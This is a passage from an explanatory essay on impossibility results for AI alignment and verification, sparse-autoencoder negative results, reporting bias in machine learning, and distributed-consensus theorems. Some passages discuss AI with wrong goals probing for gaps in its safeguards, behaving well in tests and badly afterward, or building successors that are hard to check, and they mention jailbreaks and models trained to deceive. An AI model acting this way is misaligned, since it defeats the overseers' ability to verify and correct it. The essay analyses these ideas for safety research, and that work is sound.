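The proof also assumes that the verifier can only query the system. A verifier that could read the system's parameters would only need to compare $\theta$ with 0.05. Agarwal tests such a verifier on a small network trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. The verifier tracks the range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. It certified regions covering up to 49 percent of the square and failed at 64 percent and above. Each certified region contains infinitely many points, so a finite computation guaranteed the output bound for infinitely many inputs.

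Agarwal attributes the failure on the larger regions to the second theorem. A likelier cause is that the method overestimates the ranges as it runs. The network also scored only 95 percent on Agarwal's grid of test points, so it may not have had the property everywhere.

The most useful part of the paper is about what people can still achieve by giving up one of the three properties:

| Property given up | What remains | Where it is useful |
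|---|---|---|
| Speed | A correct verdict, possibly after a very long computation | Small controllers and classifiers with limited inputs |
| Completeness | A guarantee for a limited range of inputs | Systems whose inputs engineers can bound in advance |
| Soundness | An estimate of how often the system fails | Benchmarks, adversarial testing and all other current evaluations of alignment |

Agarwal recommends that anyone who claims an AI system is safe should say which property they gave up and what the remaining guarantee does and doesn't cover. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content, but that figure applies only to OpenAI's own test prompts. If 3,000 random test conversations produced no failures, that would support the claim that fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations goes wrong, as long as real conversations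 resemble the tests.

A critic could say that the ingredients are already known, and Agarwal acknowledges that they are well established. The combination and the account of the remaining options are new, and they put old theorems to constructive use.

### Five "pillars of impossibility"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims much more. The argument begins with a paradox about machine learning, which people use because they can't list all the rules that good behavior requires. Yao argues that teaching a machine those rules would take examples that cover every rule, and that people would need the full list to produce them. This overlooks that people can often judge examples without knowing a rule. For instance, most people can tell whether a remark is rude without being able to define rudeness.

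Five "pillars" then support the paradox, and Yao says that each alone would be enough:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Nobody can check in reasonable time that a system is safe | A valid proof, for a demand of zero failures |
| Safe systems occupy none of the volume of possible systems | A proof with an error |
| Nobody can collect enough data on rare disasters | A correct count, for data that people gather by waiting |
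| The rules of safety are too long for any network to store | An informal argument |
| Making a system more capable makes it less safe | An informal argument |

The proof of the first claim takes a logical formula with $m$ yes-or-no variables and builds an AI whose inputs are combinations of values for those variables. The AI acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true, so it is safe on every input only if the formula is true for all $2^m$ combinations. Deciding this is coNP-complete. One combination that makes the formula false is enough to settle the question, but no known method can quickly confirm, for every formula, that no such combination exists.

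Yao's abstract extends this result to "non-zero error tolerances", but the proof covers only tolerances below $2^{-m}$. A single unsafe input among the $2^m$ possible inputs gives an error rate of $2^{-m}$, so these tolerances allow no unsafe inputs. Yao also writes that a practical standard, such as one error in a billion, falls within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system, but the hard range shrinks as systems accept longer inputs. The proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion only for inputs of up to 29 bits, which is less than four letters of text, and a computer can test all 540 million inputs of that length.

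For longer inputs, about three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. Running them would take a lot of computation, but less time than the age of the universe, which Yao warns verification might exceed.

In the second claim, every possible setting of a network's parameters is a point in space. Yao starts from a safe setting and argues that some small change will always make it unsafe. But Yao also states in the proof that the safety margin varies continuously, so if a setting is safe with room to spare, every sufficiently small change leaves it safe. The safe settings around it therefore take up a positive volume. For instance, if a car is safe whenever it starts to brake at least 10 meters before an obstacle, then it is safe at every setting between 10 and 20 meters.

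One of Yao's figures also counts against the claim. Among 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372 percent) met a safety threshold. If safe policies had no volume, a random sample would almost certainly contain none. A related theorem, that training will almost never reach a safe system, assumes that safe systems are even sparser. Yao reported in June 2025 that work was under way to check the core theorems with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid and so could not accept the volume argument.

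Yao also counts possible behaviors. Four input bits give 16 inputs and 65,536 yes-or-no functions of them, so if only one function is safe, a random choice is almost sure to be unsafe. The count is correct, but engineers don't choose functions at random. If the safe function always answers no, a programmer can write it in one line.

The arithmetic behind the third claim is also correct. Someone who waits for a one-in-a-million accident needs about a million trials to see one. But airlines use simulators to train pilots for engine failures instead of waiting for an engine to fail.

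Another of Yao's theorems holds that for any list of alignment techniques, there is an AI that none of them can align. An easy counterexample is a technique that replaces any AI it receives with one that always declines to help. Yao's definition counts an output as safe if it does no harm, so this technique always succeeds. Because the resulting AI is useless, a better theorem would have to include usefulness in the goal.

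### Which worst case

Yao expects readers to object that the results are worst-case, and answers that capable AI turns every deployment into a worst case. A system with the wrong goals will look for the situations where its safeguards fail. It may behave well in tests and badly afterward, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

These are good reasons to care about rare bad inputs, but the coNP result is about worst-case systems. It shows that some systems are hard to check, not that a given system has bad inputs, and developers can influence which systems they build. The answer would work if training tended to produce systems that are hard to check, or if an AI designed its successors to be hard to check. Both are possible, but Yao doesn't argue for either.

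Yao concludes that people must limit the capabilities of AI, accept risks they can't rule out, or invent systems that are safe by construction. These are sensible options even for someone who rejects most of the proofs. Yao's description of the results varies, much as von Neumann's did. Yao describes them in one passage as "not a declaration of impossibility" and in another calls the five pillars an "airtight case".

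### From "can" to "must"

A second paper, Yao's *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), is about building AI systems rather than checking them. A universal approximator is a type of system that can imitate any continuous function as closely as desired if it is large enough. Neural networks are the main example. A "catastrophe", in Yao's usage, is a place where a small change in the input causes a large change in behavior. Yao argues that almost all functions are full of catastrophes and that universal approximators can represent such functions, so any useful universal approximator must have catastrophes nearly everywhere.

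The last step doesn't follow. A piano can play any sequence of notes, including wrong ones, but that doesn't mean every performance is full of wrong notes.

To close the gap, Yao cites adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Yao takes them as proof that real tasks require unstable behavior. They are a real weakness of current networks, but they suggest that the tasks require stable behavior. When a slightly altered picture of a cat makes a network answer "toaster", the right answer is still "cat", so the correct function is stable there and the network has failed to learn it.

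The first premise is doubtful too. Yao uses a theorem by Hassler Whitney to claim that almost every smooth function has singular points everywhere, but the theorem is about typical smooth maps of the plane. Their singular points lie along curves, so most of the plane has none. Sudden changes also aren't always harmful. A thermostat that switches on the heating at 18 degrees should behave very differently at 17.9 and 18.1.

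Yao uses the main theorem to derive the failure of whole research programs. These include automated verification, AI-assisted alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside networks), and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can evaluate their claims. In each case, Yao argues that the method needs a universal approximator, that universal approximators are catastrophic, and that the method therefore fails. Yao adds a corollary that any system able to find a loophole in the argument would itself be subject to the same impossibilities, but that wouldn't close the loophole.

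Even if the main theorem were true, the derivations would fail wherever something simple can check the work of something complicated. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* why this is possible for mathematical proofs. An AI may make things up when it writes a proof, but a proof checker will reject an invalid proof and make the AI try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, so the guarantee depends on the checker, not the AI.

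### Proofs for real programs

Long before these papers, Lipton's *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* (2009) gave the main objection to broad uses of Turing's theorem. Lipton accepts the theorem but points out that programmers write most real programs in a way that often makes it easy to see that they stop. Byron Cook's TERMINATOR project at Microsoft was already having good success in determining whether programs could hang the operating system.

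Lipton thinks an impossibility proof is only as strong as its assumptions about what people are allowed to try. He recalls a paper from the early 1900s that proved no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The physics was right, but the proof tacitly assumed that the rocket's mass stays constant, when a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel. The mistake also pointed to a solution, because a rocket that drops its empty stages loses mass faster.

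Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far larger example of checking real programs. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which programmers use to build other software. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the work.

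According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on inputs under 64 megabytes. Such inputs can be up to about 500 million bits long, so the guarantee covers far more inputs than anyone could test.

None of this contradicts Rice's theorem, which rules out a procedure that works for every program. Anthropic needed only a proof for each of these programs. The theorem also applies to programs as given, whereas engineers can change theirs. If a bug makes a proof fail, they can fix it and try again, and they can rewrite a program until it is easy to check.

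Defenders of the sweeping results can fairly reply that these proofs cover narrow properties that people can state exactly. A crash can be defined exactly, but "don't manipulate people" has no such definition, and Yao reasonably asks what its complete specification would be. A library that never crashes may still turn a photograph into the wrong picture. The guarantees also apply only to a model of one type of processor and operating system, at 239 chosen entry points. And people wrote these libraries as readable code, whereas a language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training.

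But this reply gives up the appeal to Rice's theorem, which applies only to properties with exact definitions. If nobody can define alignment exactly, the obstacle is the missing definition, and no result about checkers shows that people can't find a good enough one for at least part of what they want.

A mathematician who commented on Lipton's post warned against assuming that undecidability matters only in contrived cases. He gave the example of tilings. No procedure can decide, for every set of shapes, whether copies of them can cover a plane without gaps or overlaps. If every set that covers the plane could do so in a repeating pattern, a procedure could decide this by trying larger and larger patches until it found one that repeats or a size at which no patch fits. So some sets of shapes must cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat, and mathematicians have found some, including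 Roger Penrose's tiles. Similarly, Rice's theorem guarantees that any automatic test for an exactly defined safety property will fail on some programs. Researchers could look for realistic examples of such programs to learn what the test fails to detect.

### Stating the limits

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) has a table of more than forty impossibility results that notes whether anyone has proved each one. The table lists the theorem about inferring preferences as proved. It lists the claim that people can't interrupt intelligent agents as unproved, because the claim holds only under limited assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems "are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit application."

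One result Brcic and Yampolskiy criticize is Yampolskiy's own proof that humanity can't safely control an intelligence superior to its own. The proof rules out only what he calls explicit control, in which the machine takes every order literally, and it relies on self-referential orders such as "Disobey this order", which nothing can carry out. They point out that the same proof would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves. People do control themselves well enough for most purposes, so the proof must be using a stricter notion of control than anyone needs.

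They reach a similar verdict on the claim that people can't predict a superhuman AI. The proof rules out precise and consistent prediction, but imperfect predictions could still be good enough. They conclude more generally that logic rules out 100 percent guarantees but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. They then ask how high the probability would have to be, which can't be determined from any of these theorems.

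Großmann uses the same literature more cautiously than Yao does. He cites Agarwal's two theorems but takes only the hardness result from Yao and describes it as a finding about certain settings with strict safety requirements. He calls these "general worst-case results" and says they don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. He thinks narrow alignment problems may well be solvable. He defends worst-case analysis only for people who want a general guarantee, because such a guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases.

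He also considers the objection that nearly perfect alignment would be good enough, and agrees that it would be for many applications. But people may use a system millions of times, and a failure can spread if systems copy themselves or influence one another. At one failure in a million uses, a system used a billion times a day would fail 1,000 times a day, which may or may not be acceptable depending on what a failure does.

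Großmann's heading "Alignment is not solvable" is stronger than the theorems he cites. They limit what people can certify, but an uncertified system may still be aligned. His more careful conclusion, that alignment is continuing work and not something to verify once, needs much less support. Sweeping impossibility claims are easier to dismiss because a single exception refutes them, and a reader who finds an exception may not look for the part that is true.

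### Whether a proof would change anyone's conduct

Some people want an impossibility proof for its effect on public debate. The forum post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* recalls that Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. If they had found that it could, the post argues, governments would have had a clear reason to secure the world's uranium and police its use. The post proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible, where alignment means a guarantee that people stay in control however intelligent AI becomes. It imagines a senator using the proof to ask the head of an AI company whether he is knowingly working to replace humanity.

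Karl von Wendt, a forum member, supported the discussion but doubted that a proof would change much. He thought people already know enough to stop, because nobody should start an uncontrolled reaction before knowing how to contain it, whether or not containment is possible in principle. He saw the real problem as so many people not believing that AI could become uncontrollable. A proof would need assumptions about superintelligence, and people who dismiss the danger as science fiction would dismiss those assumptions too. He wrote an answer for the executive to give the senator, saying that the company makes sure one of the proof's assumptions doesn't hold for its system and that another is "pure science-fiction". The original poster conceded the point and planned to revise the proposal to take that exchange into account.

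An executive could easily dismiss Yao's papers by truthfully replying that the company doesn't demand zero failures or choose its models at random. Agarwal's paper would be harder to dismiss, because answering it would require the company to say what its tests cover.

Another commenter on *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* compared the proposal to a result in economics. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that under certain conditions prices exist at which supply equals demand in every market at once. Some people concluded that the theorem was useless as a guide to policy because its conditions are so unrealistic. Others took it as a sign that real markets probably work well. A proof about alignment might divide its readers in the same way.

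The post's author also suspected that the field has a blind spot, since the people who understand the problem tend to be those who want to fix it. Some other writers on alignment object that the field funds research on the assumption that a solution exists. They want at least a few researchers to try to prove the opposite, as Gödel did when leading mathematicians were trying to show that mathematics is complete and consistent. This is a fair point about how to divide effort, but the forty-odd results in Brcic and Yampolskiy's table weaken any claim that nobody has tried. A commenter suggested awarding the prize for a proof in either direction, and the post's author agreed.

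The most detailed objection in the discussion began with the halting problem. Turing's theorem hasn't stopped anyone from writing useful programs that provably stop, and people need only one aligned AI, not a test that works for every AI. Ruling that out would require a proof that no AI can ever be shown to be aligned, which is a much stronger claim. Even then, a developer could claim to be 99.9 percent sure that an AI was aligned. The commenter added that if the world agreed never to launch a powerful AI without a mathematical proof of alignment, those who want caution would already have mostly won, because nearly all the dangerous scenarios involve someone willing to go ahead without one.

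## A negative experimental result that changed a research program

People who reject an impossibility theorem usually reject one of its assumptions. An experiment leaves less to dispute because it shows what happened when somebody tried a method, so a measured failure may persuade more people than a proof. In March 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a method it had invested in heavily, had performed worse than a much simpler method on a practical task. The team then made research on them a lower priority.

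### What a sparse autoencoder does

Each layer of a language model represents each piece of text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognize. Many researchers think the model stores each concept as a pattern across the whole list.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these patterns. It re-expresses a list of activations $x$ as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from those features. Engineers train one common kind to minimize

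$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features}).$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. One autoencoder for Google's model Gemma 2 has about 131,000 features, of which about 114 are active at a time. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "mentions of living rooms".

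Researchers don't specify which concepts an autoencoder should find, so it might find some that nobody had thought of. At their most ambitious, researchers hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, which people could search for dangerous ones. But no one has the true list to compare against, so researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how well they rebuilt the activations. In May 2024, the forum post *EIS XIII* criticized Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders for relying on illustrative examples without showing that the method was "helpful and competitive" for finding and fixing problems.

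### Detecting harmful requests

The DeepMind team collected evidence of this kind. In the team's report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious safety goals, they should already make some practical task easier. The team chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Some of the requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training.

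The baseline was a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total is high enough. Engineers set the weights using examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless. An autoencoder probe does the same with a few features instead of thousands of activations.

The team thought the autoencoder probes might outperform linear probes on unfamiliar kinds of request, though they didn't expect this on familiar ones. A linear probe can use any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples, such as punctuation. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less able to do so.

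Smith and colleagues therefore tested the probes on different data from the data they used for training. The training set had 4,046 requests, some with jailbreaks and some with additions that made a harmful-looking request innocent. For instance, someone who asks how many words a dangerous request contains isn't asking for help with it. The test set had 3,850 requests from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent additions that the probes had never seen.

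The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training requests, 1.0 on 1,014 new requests of the same kind, and 0.999 on the shifted data. A probe with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training requests. A probe with about 20 features did well on new requests of the same kind but distinctly worse on the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

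The team also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$, to see whether the autoencoders were discarding useful information. Compared with a probe on the original activations, these lost the following amounts:

| Autoencoder | Training requests | New requests of the same kind | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

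The loss is negligible on familiar requests and more than ten times larger on unfamiliar ones, so an engineer who tested only familiar requests would have missed it.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had already used them to clean the data. One feature responded to question marks, and it separated harmful from harmless requests because only the harmless collection contained questions. Fixing this flaw in the data helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the flaw without autoencoders, given more time.

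### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked the same question much more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Their work is not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both reports. The team collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and tested difficult conditions: very few examples, far more examples of one answer than the other, wrong labels, and data that differed from the training data.

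The researchers imagined an engineer who tries five standard methods on validation data and uses whichever does best. They then let the engineer also choose from autoencoder probes and checked whether results on separate test data improved. Because the choice was made on validation data, the test scores couldn't influence it. Under ordinary conditions, the engineer chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. When examples were scarce or unbalanced, adding the autoencoder probes brought no improvement on average.

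When labels are wrong or the data has shifted, validation data is a poor guide to test performance, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one autoencoder probe directly with a linear probe. The linear probe did better on average in both conditions, although only eight datasets had shifted data.

Kantamneni and colleagues published their paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. In a post about it, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that promising results kept disappearing when they looked for a stronger baseline. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win". Their findings were "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

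### The decision and the replies

Smith and colleagues found their own results "disheartening", but those results alone would not have made them change direction. They also considered the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, other groups' failures to use autoencoders to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge from them, and the small number of convincing successes. They turned to other topics, such as comparing models with one another and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring puzzling behavior, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

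Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes. If so, the experiment shows that interpretability has little to offer on this task, but it is weak evidence about autoencoders in particular. The team had partly conceded this in its report. "Harmful intent" may depend on many concepts and on the labeler's judgment, in which case no short list of features could capture it. A team member replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

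Marks thought it would be fairer to let people read the features' labels and remove irrelevant features. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using an AI model to judge the labels, on three tasks where autoencoder probes did badly with shifted data. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the model ranked a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for materials in scientific experiments last. Reducing the probe from eight features to the most relevant one raised the score by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. These gains are small but suggest that Marks's version deserves a larger test.

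Another reader offered an argument that resembles an impossibility proof. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack. The reader concluded that the autoencoder probe starts at a big disadvantage. The premise is a mathematical fact, but the autoencoder probe could still perform better, because a probe with fewer options can learn more reliably from limited data. Only an experiment could show whether this advantage was large enough to outweigh the lost information.

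*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) makes the main defense, which separates acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. Detecting harmful intent involves a known concept, because people already know what they are looking for. An auditor might instead use an autoencoder to discover that a model's decisions depend on something nobody had thought to check. On this view, the negative results apply only to known concepts and are not a reason to avoid using autoencoders for discovery.

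This fits the team's experience with the question marks, but autoencoders used for discovery also need to be compared with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used simple probes to find similar flaws in datasets. Marks mentions an exercise in which researchers looked for a model's hidden objective, and searching its training data by meaning was a good alternative to autoencoders. One participant in the discussion thought it was still unclear whether autoencoders generate better hypotheses than other techniques.

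In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues worked around the lack of a true list of features by building artificial data whose features they knew. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations in important ways, but the result shows that a good reconstruction is no evidence of a complete list. The more modest claim that autoencoders can turn up useful surprises could still hold, since a method that misses most features may still find one that nobody expected.

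### Why people took the result seriously

The defenders disputed what the experiment meant, but not the scores. That is some evidence that measurement reduces resistance, although other things also helped. Many groups worked on sparse autoencoders, and some used the ones DeepMind had released, so readers could see whose work the finding affected. The linear probe showed that the task was possible, so people couldn't blame the task for the failure. The researchers had invested in the method and hoped for the opposite result. They also acted on what they found, which the LessWrong moderator who promoted the post gave as a reason for choosing it.

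We can't tell from one case how much of this was due to the numbers. *EIS XIII* had raised much the same doubt ten months earlier without a comparable experiment, but it also differed in criticizing other people's work, while the DeepMind team was criticizing its own.

An experiment shows failure only for the versions of a method that someone has tested. The DeepMind team tested several ways of training autoencoders, but on one model and one main task. Smith and colleagues say it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", and they point to a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, that had reduced some known faults. A researcher who accepts their results can still reasonably try to build a better autoencoder. An impossibility theorem is stronger in this respect. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem about preferences applies to every method that relies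 on behavior alone, including methods nobody has invented yet, so a better algorithm won't help.

### Missing negative results in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often don't report when a method fails. The most detailed evidence comes from research on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods do. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared the two. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning did better, 4 that it did worse, and 2 that the results were similar or mixed.

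McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 favorable comparisons were fair. A standard solver can run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, so a fair test has to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. It also has to use an efficient standard solver. By these rules, 60 of the 76 articles (79 percent) had used a weak baseline. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven. In the most cited article, the speedup fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold.

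Of the 232 abstracts in a separate random sample that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones.

McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 articles with 60 others that used a method known to be slower than standard solvers. Abstracts reported relative speed in 80 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second. These percentages are not directly comparable, because articles were included in the first group only if they compared speeds. Of the seven articles in the second group that reported speed anywhere, five (71 percent) did so in the abstract. Still, only 7 of the 60 articles mentioned a well-known disadvantage of their method.

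McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that their evidence of biased reporting is not proof, and that other areas may differ. Psychologists have a cleaner test because some journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows its outcome. According to figures collected in Lee's *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 44 percent of 71 such papers reported positive results, compared with 96 percent of 152 ordinary papers.

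In *Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022), Beese, Altunbaş and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion about papers that criticize earlier work. They labeled about 1,550 abstracts by hand, from very critical to very positive, and trained a model to rate more than 41,000 papers. Only 3.9 percent of language processing papers and 2.3 percent of machine learning papers were negative. But in a sample of 5,453 accepted and 14,974 rejected papers, the strongly negative ones were more likely than average to be accepted. Strongly negative papers also received more citations.

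These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of negative result. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) defines a negative result as a failure to show that a proposed method significantly outperforms existing ones. A researcher whose new idea fails has little to criticize in other people's work. Beese and colleagues give the example of a negative paper showing that a celebrated language model had scored 77 percent on a reasoning test by exploiting statistical cues in the data. The autoencoder results are negative in both senses, since the method failed to beat its baselines and many people were already using it. However, the acceptance figures are based on very few strongly negative papers, and researchers may submit only their better critical papers.

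### What conferences do with negative results

Some researchers have created separate venues for failed ideas. In December 2020, Forde, Ruiz and colleagues held the first *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* workshop, for elegant ideas that disappoint in practice. The organizers preferred papers that explained why a method failed, but did not require an explanation if the authors showed why the failure was interesting.

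The April 2026 ICBINB workshop was about the limitations of language models, including failures of alignment. According to ICBINB (2026), the publication system still tends to favor positive results. Papers could be at most four pages long, and the workshop offered an award for the most surprising negative result (ICBINB, *Reviewer Guidelines*, 2026). According to the seventh Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2026), the near-universal focus on benchmark scores makes the problem worse in language research.

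Main conferences vary in what they count as significant. The review form of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, lists strong theoretical insights and "well-supported empirical improvements" as examples of a significant contribution. A theorem could qualify under this wording more easily than an experiment that found no improvement.

In April 2026 NeurIPS explained that authors submitting to its main track would now choose a contribution type, one of which was "Negative Results". One of the model papers for this type is an impossibility theorem about fairness. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, authors need to analyze a failed experiment, not just report it, and the finding should change how researchers approach an important question. But they don't have to offer a remedy, so a reviewer could no longer fault such a paper merely for proposing few solutions, as one did with the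 preference theorem in 2018.

A negative result must also contradict something that many people believe. One example in the guidelines is a proof that a straight line can't separate two groups whose boundary is curved. The proof is rigorous, clear and important, but it isn't original, because readers already know the result or would find it unsurprising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies might fail this test, since the conference accepted it in 2020 partly because it formalized what people already believed. The paper could instead be submitted under "Theory", where a new formal framework can count as significant and reviewers shouldn't penalize a paper for lacking experiments.

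## Impossibility results that changed practice in other fields

NeurIPS offers an impossibility theorem about fairness as a model for researchers with negative results. Fairness is one of two fields where such theorems clearly reached people who build and use real systems. The other is distributed computing, the study of machines that work together by sending each other messages. The main theorem in each field was partly known already, so novelty alone doesn't explain why outsiders took these theorems seriously.

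### Agreement when one machine may crash

Suppose a bank keeps its accounts on three machines and a customer transfers money. The machines must either all record the transfer or all discard it. Machines sometimes crash, so the bank wants a procedure that lets the others still agree on which to do. In the early 1980s, database researchers were designing such procedures and arguing informally that they worked.

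In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no procedure can guarantee a decision under these conditions:

- Each machine is deterministic, so its next step depends only on its current state and the message it receives.
- The network is asynchronous. Messages can take any length of time, machines can run at any speed, and they have no clocks with which to time one another. No machine can tell whether another has crashed or is only slow.
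- One machine may crash, simply by stopping.
- Every message eventually arrives, intact and exactly once.

The proof rules out a modest goal. Each machine starts with a vote of 0 or 1, no two machines may decide differently, and at least one must eventually decide. Both 0 and 1 must be possible decisions, which excludes a procedure that always answers 0. Because the proof rules out this goal in a reliable network, it also rules out harder goals in less reliable networks.

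The proof first shows that the starting votes can't always settle the decision. Suppose that three machines decide 0 when their votes are 000 and 1 when their votes are 111. Changing one vote at a time leads from 000 to 001 to 011 to 111. If every set of votes settled the decision in advance, the decision would switch somewhere along this chain, for example between 001 and 011. Those two starts differ only in the second machine's vote. If that machine crashes before it sends anything, the other two have the same information in both cases, so they must decide the same way. At least one set of votes therefore leaves the decision open.

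Fischer and his colleagues next show that the decision can stay open forever. Suppose it is open now, and a message is waiting for machine P. There is always a moment, perhaps after some other messages have arrived, when P can receive it and the decision remains open.

If there were no such moment, the outcome would at some point depend on whether the waiting message arrived before or after one other message. The order can't matter if the other message is for a different machine, because each message affects only the machine that receives it. So both messages must be for P. If P stops responding at that point, the other machines have to decide without it, since it may have crashed. But P may only be slow, and its two messages can still arrive in the order that leads to the opposite decision, which is a contradiction.

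Repeating this step gives each machine its oldest message in turn, always at a moment that keeps the decision open. Every message arrives and no machine crashes, yet the machines never decide. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because the others must always be ready to go on without P.

This worst-case result shows that the machines can go on forever without deciding, not that they are likely to. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility*, a walkthrough of the proof, points out that engineers can make the chance of this as small as they like, and that real networks aren't always fully asynchronous. Harvard's course notes *Failure detectors* call the theorem "both true and wildly unintuitive" and ask how Google can work at all. Their answer is that real machines have sources of information that the theorem excludes, such as clocks and random numbers.

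### Ways around the theorem

Michael Ben-Or dropped the first condition in 1983. In his procedure, machines that can't reach a decision toss coins until enough of the tosses match. No two machines ever decide differently, and they eventually decide with probability 1, though nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer relaxed the timing condition by assuming that the network may be unreliable for a while but that, after some unknown moment, messages arrive within a time limit. One machine at a time acts as coordinator and proposes a value, which needs the support of a majority. With five machines, any two groups of three share at least one member, so a later coordinator always receives any value that an earlier majority supported. The machines may fail to decide while the network is unreliable, but they never decide on different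 values. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, a survey of her career, Lynch (2025) describes this work as a precursor of Paxos, a procedure whose variants engineers now use widely.

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, took a third approach in 1996. They gave each machine a failure detector, which lists the machines that appear to have crashed. In practice, the detector is usually a timer. If machine A receives nothing from machine B for one second, A puts B on its list. If B's message then arrives, A takes B off the list and waits two seconds next time.

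The detector can make infinitely many mistakes, as long as a majority of the machines keep working, some working machine eventually notices each crash, and at least one working machine is eventually free of suspicion. Chandra and Toueg note that nobody can build even this detector in a fully asynchronous network, since that would contradict the 1985 theorem. But the detector only has to be right for long enough to reach a decision. With Vassos Hadzilacos, they also proved that this is the least information about crashes that suffices when a majority keeps working, an unusually exact answer to what must be added to get around an impossibility theorem.

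Other researchers changed the goal to approximate agreement, which machines in an asynchronous network can reach even if a few of them are faulty. Sensors, for example, might only need to settle on nearly the same temperature.

These researchers were all responding to the theorem, whereas the physicists who developed supersymmetry were not trying to get around Coleman and Mandula's result. Thornley later applied these researchers' method to his shutdown theorems, but they had more to work with than he did, because engineers already had clocks and random numbers.

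### Lynch's answer to "What good are impossibility results, anyway?"

Lynch remembers that leading researchers had to check the theorem's proof several times before they believed it. But one system designer said "of course", because she already knew from experience that this kind of thing couldn't be done. Fischer and his colleagues themselves wrote that the procedures then in use all seemed to have an interval in which one slow machine could leave the rest waiting indefinitely, and that the theorem confirmed "a widely believed tenet in the folklore".

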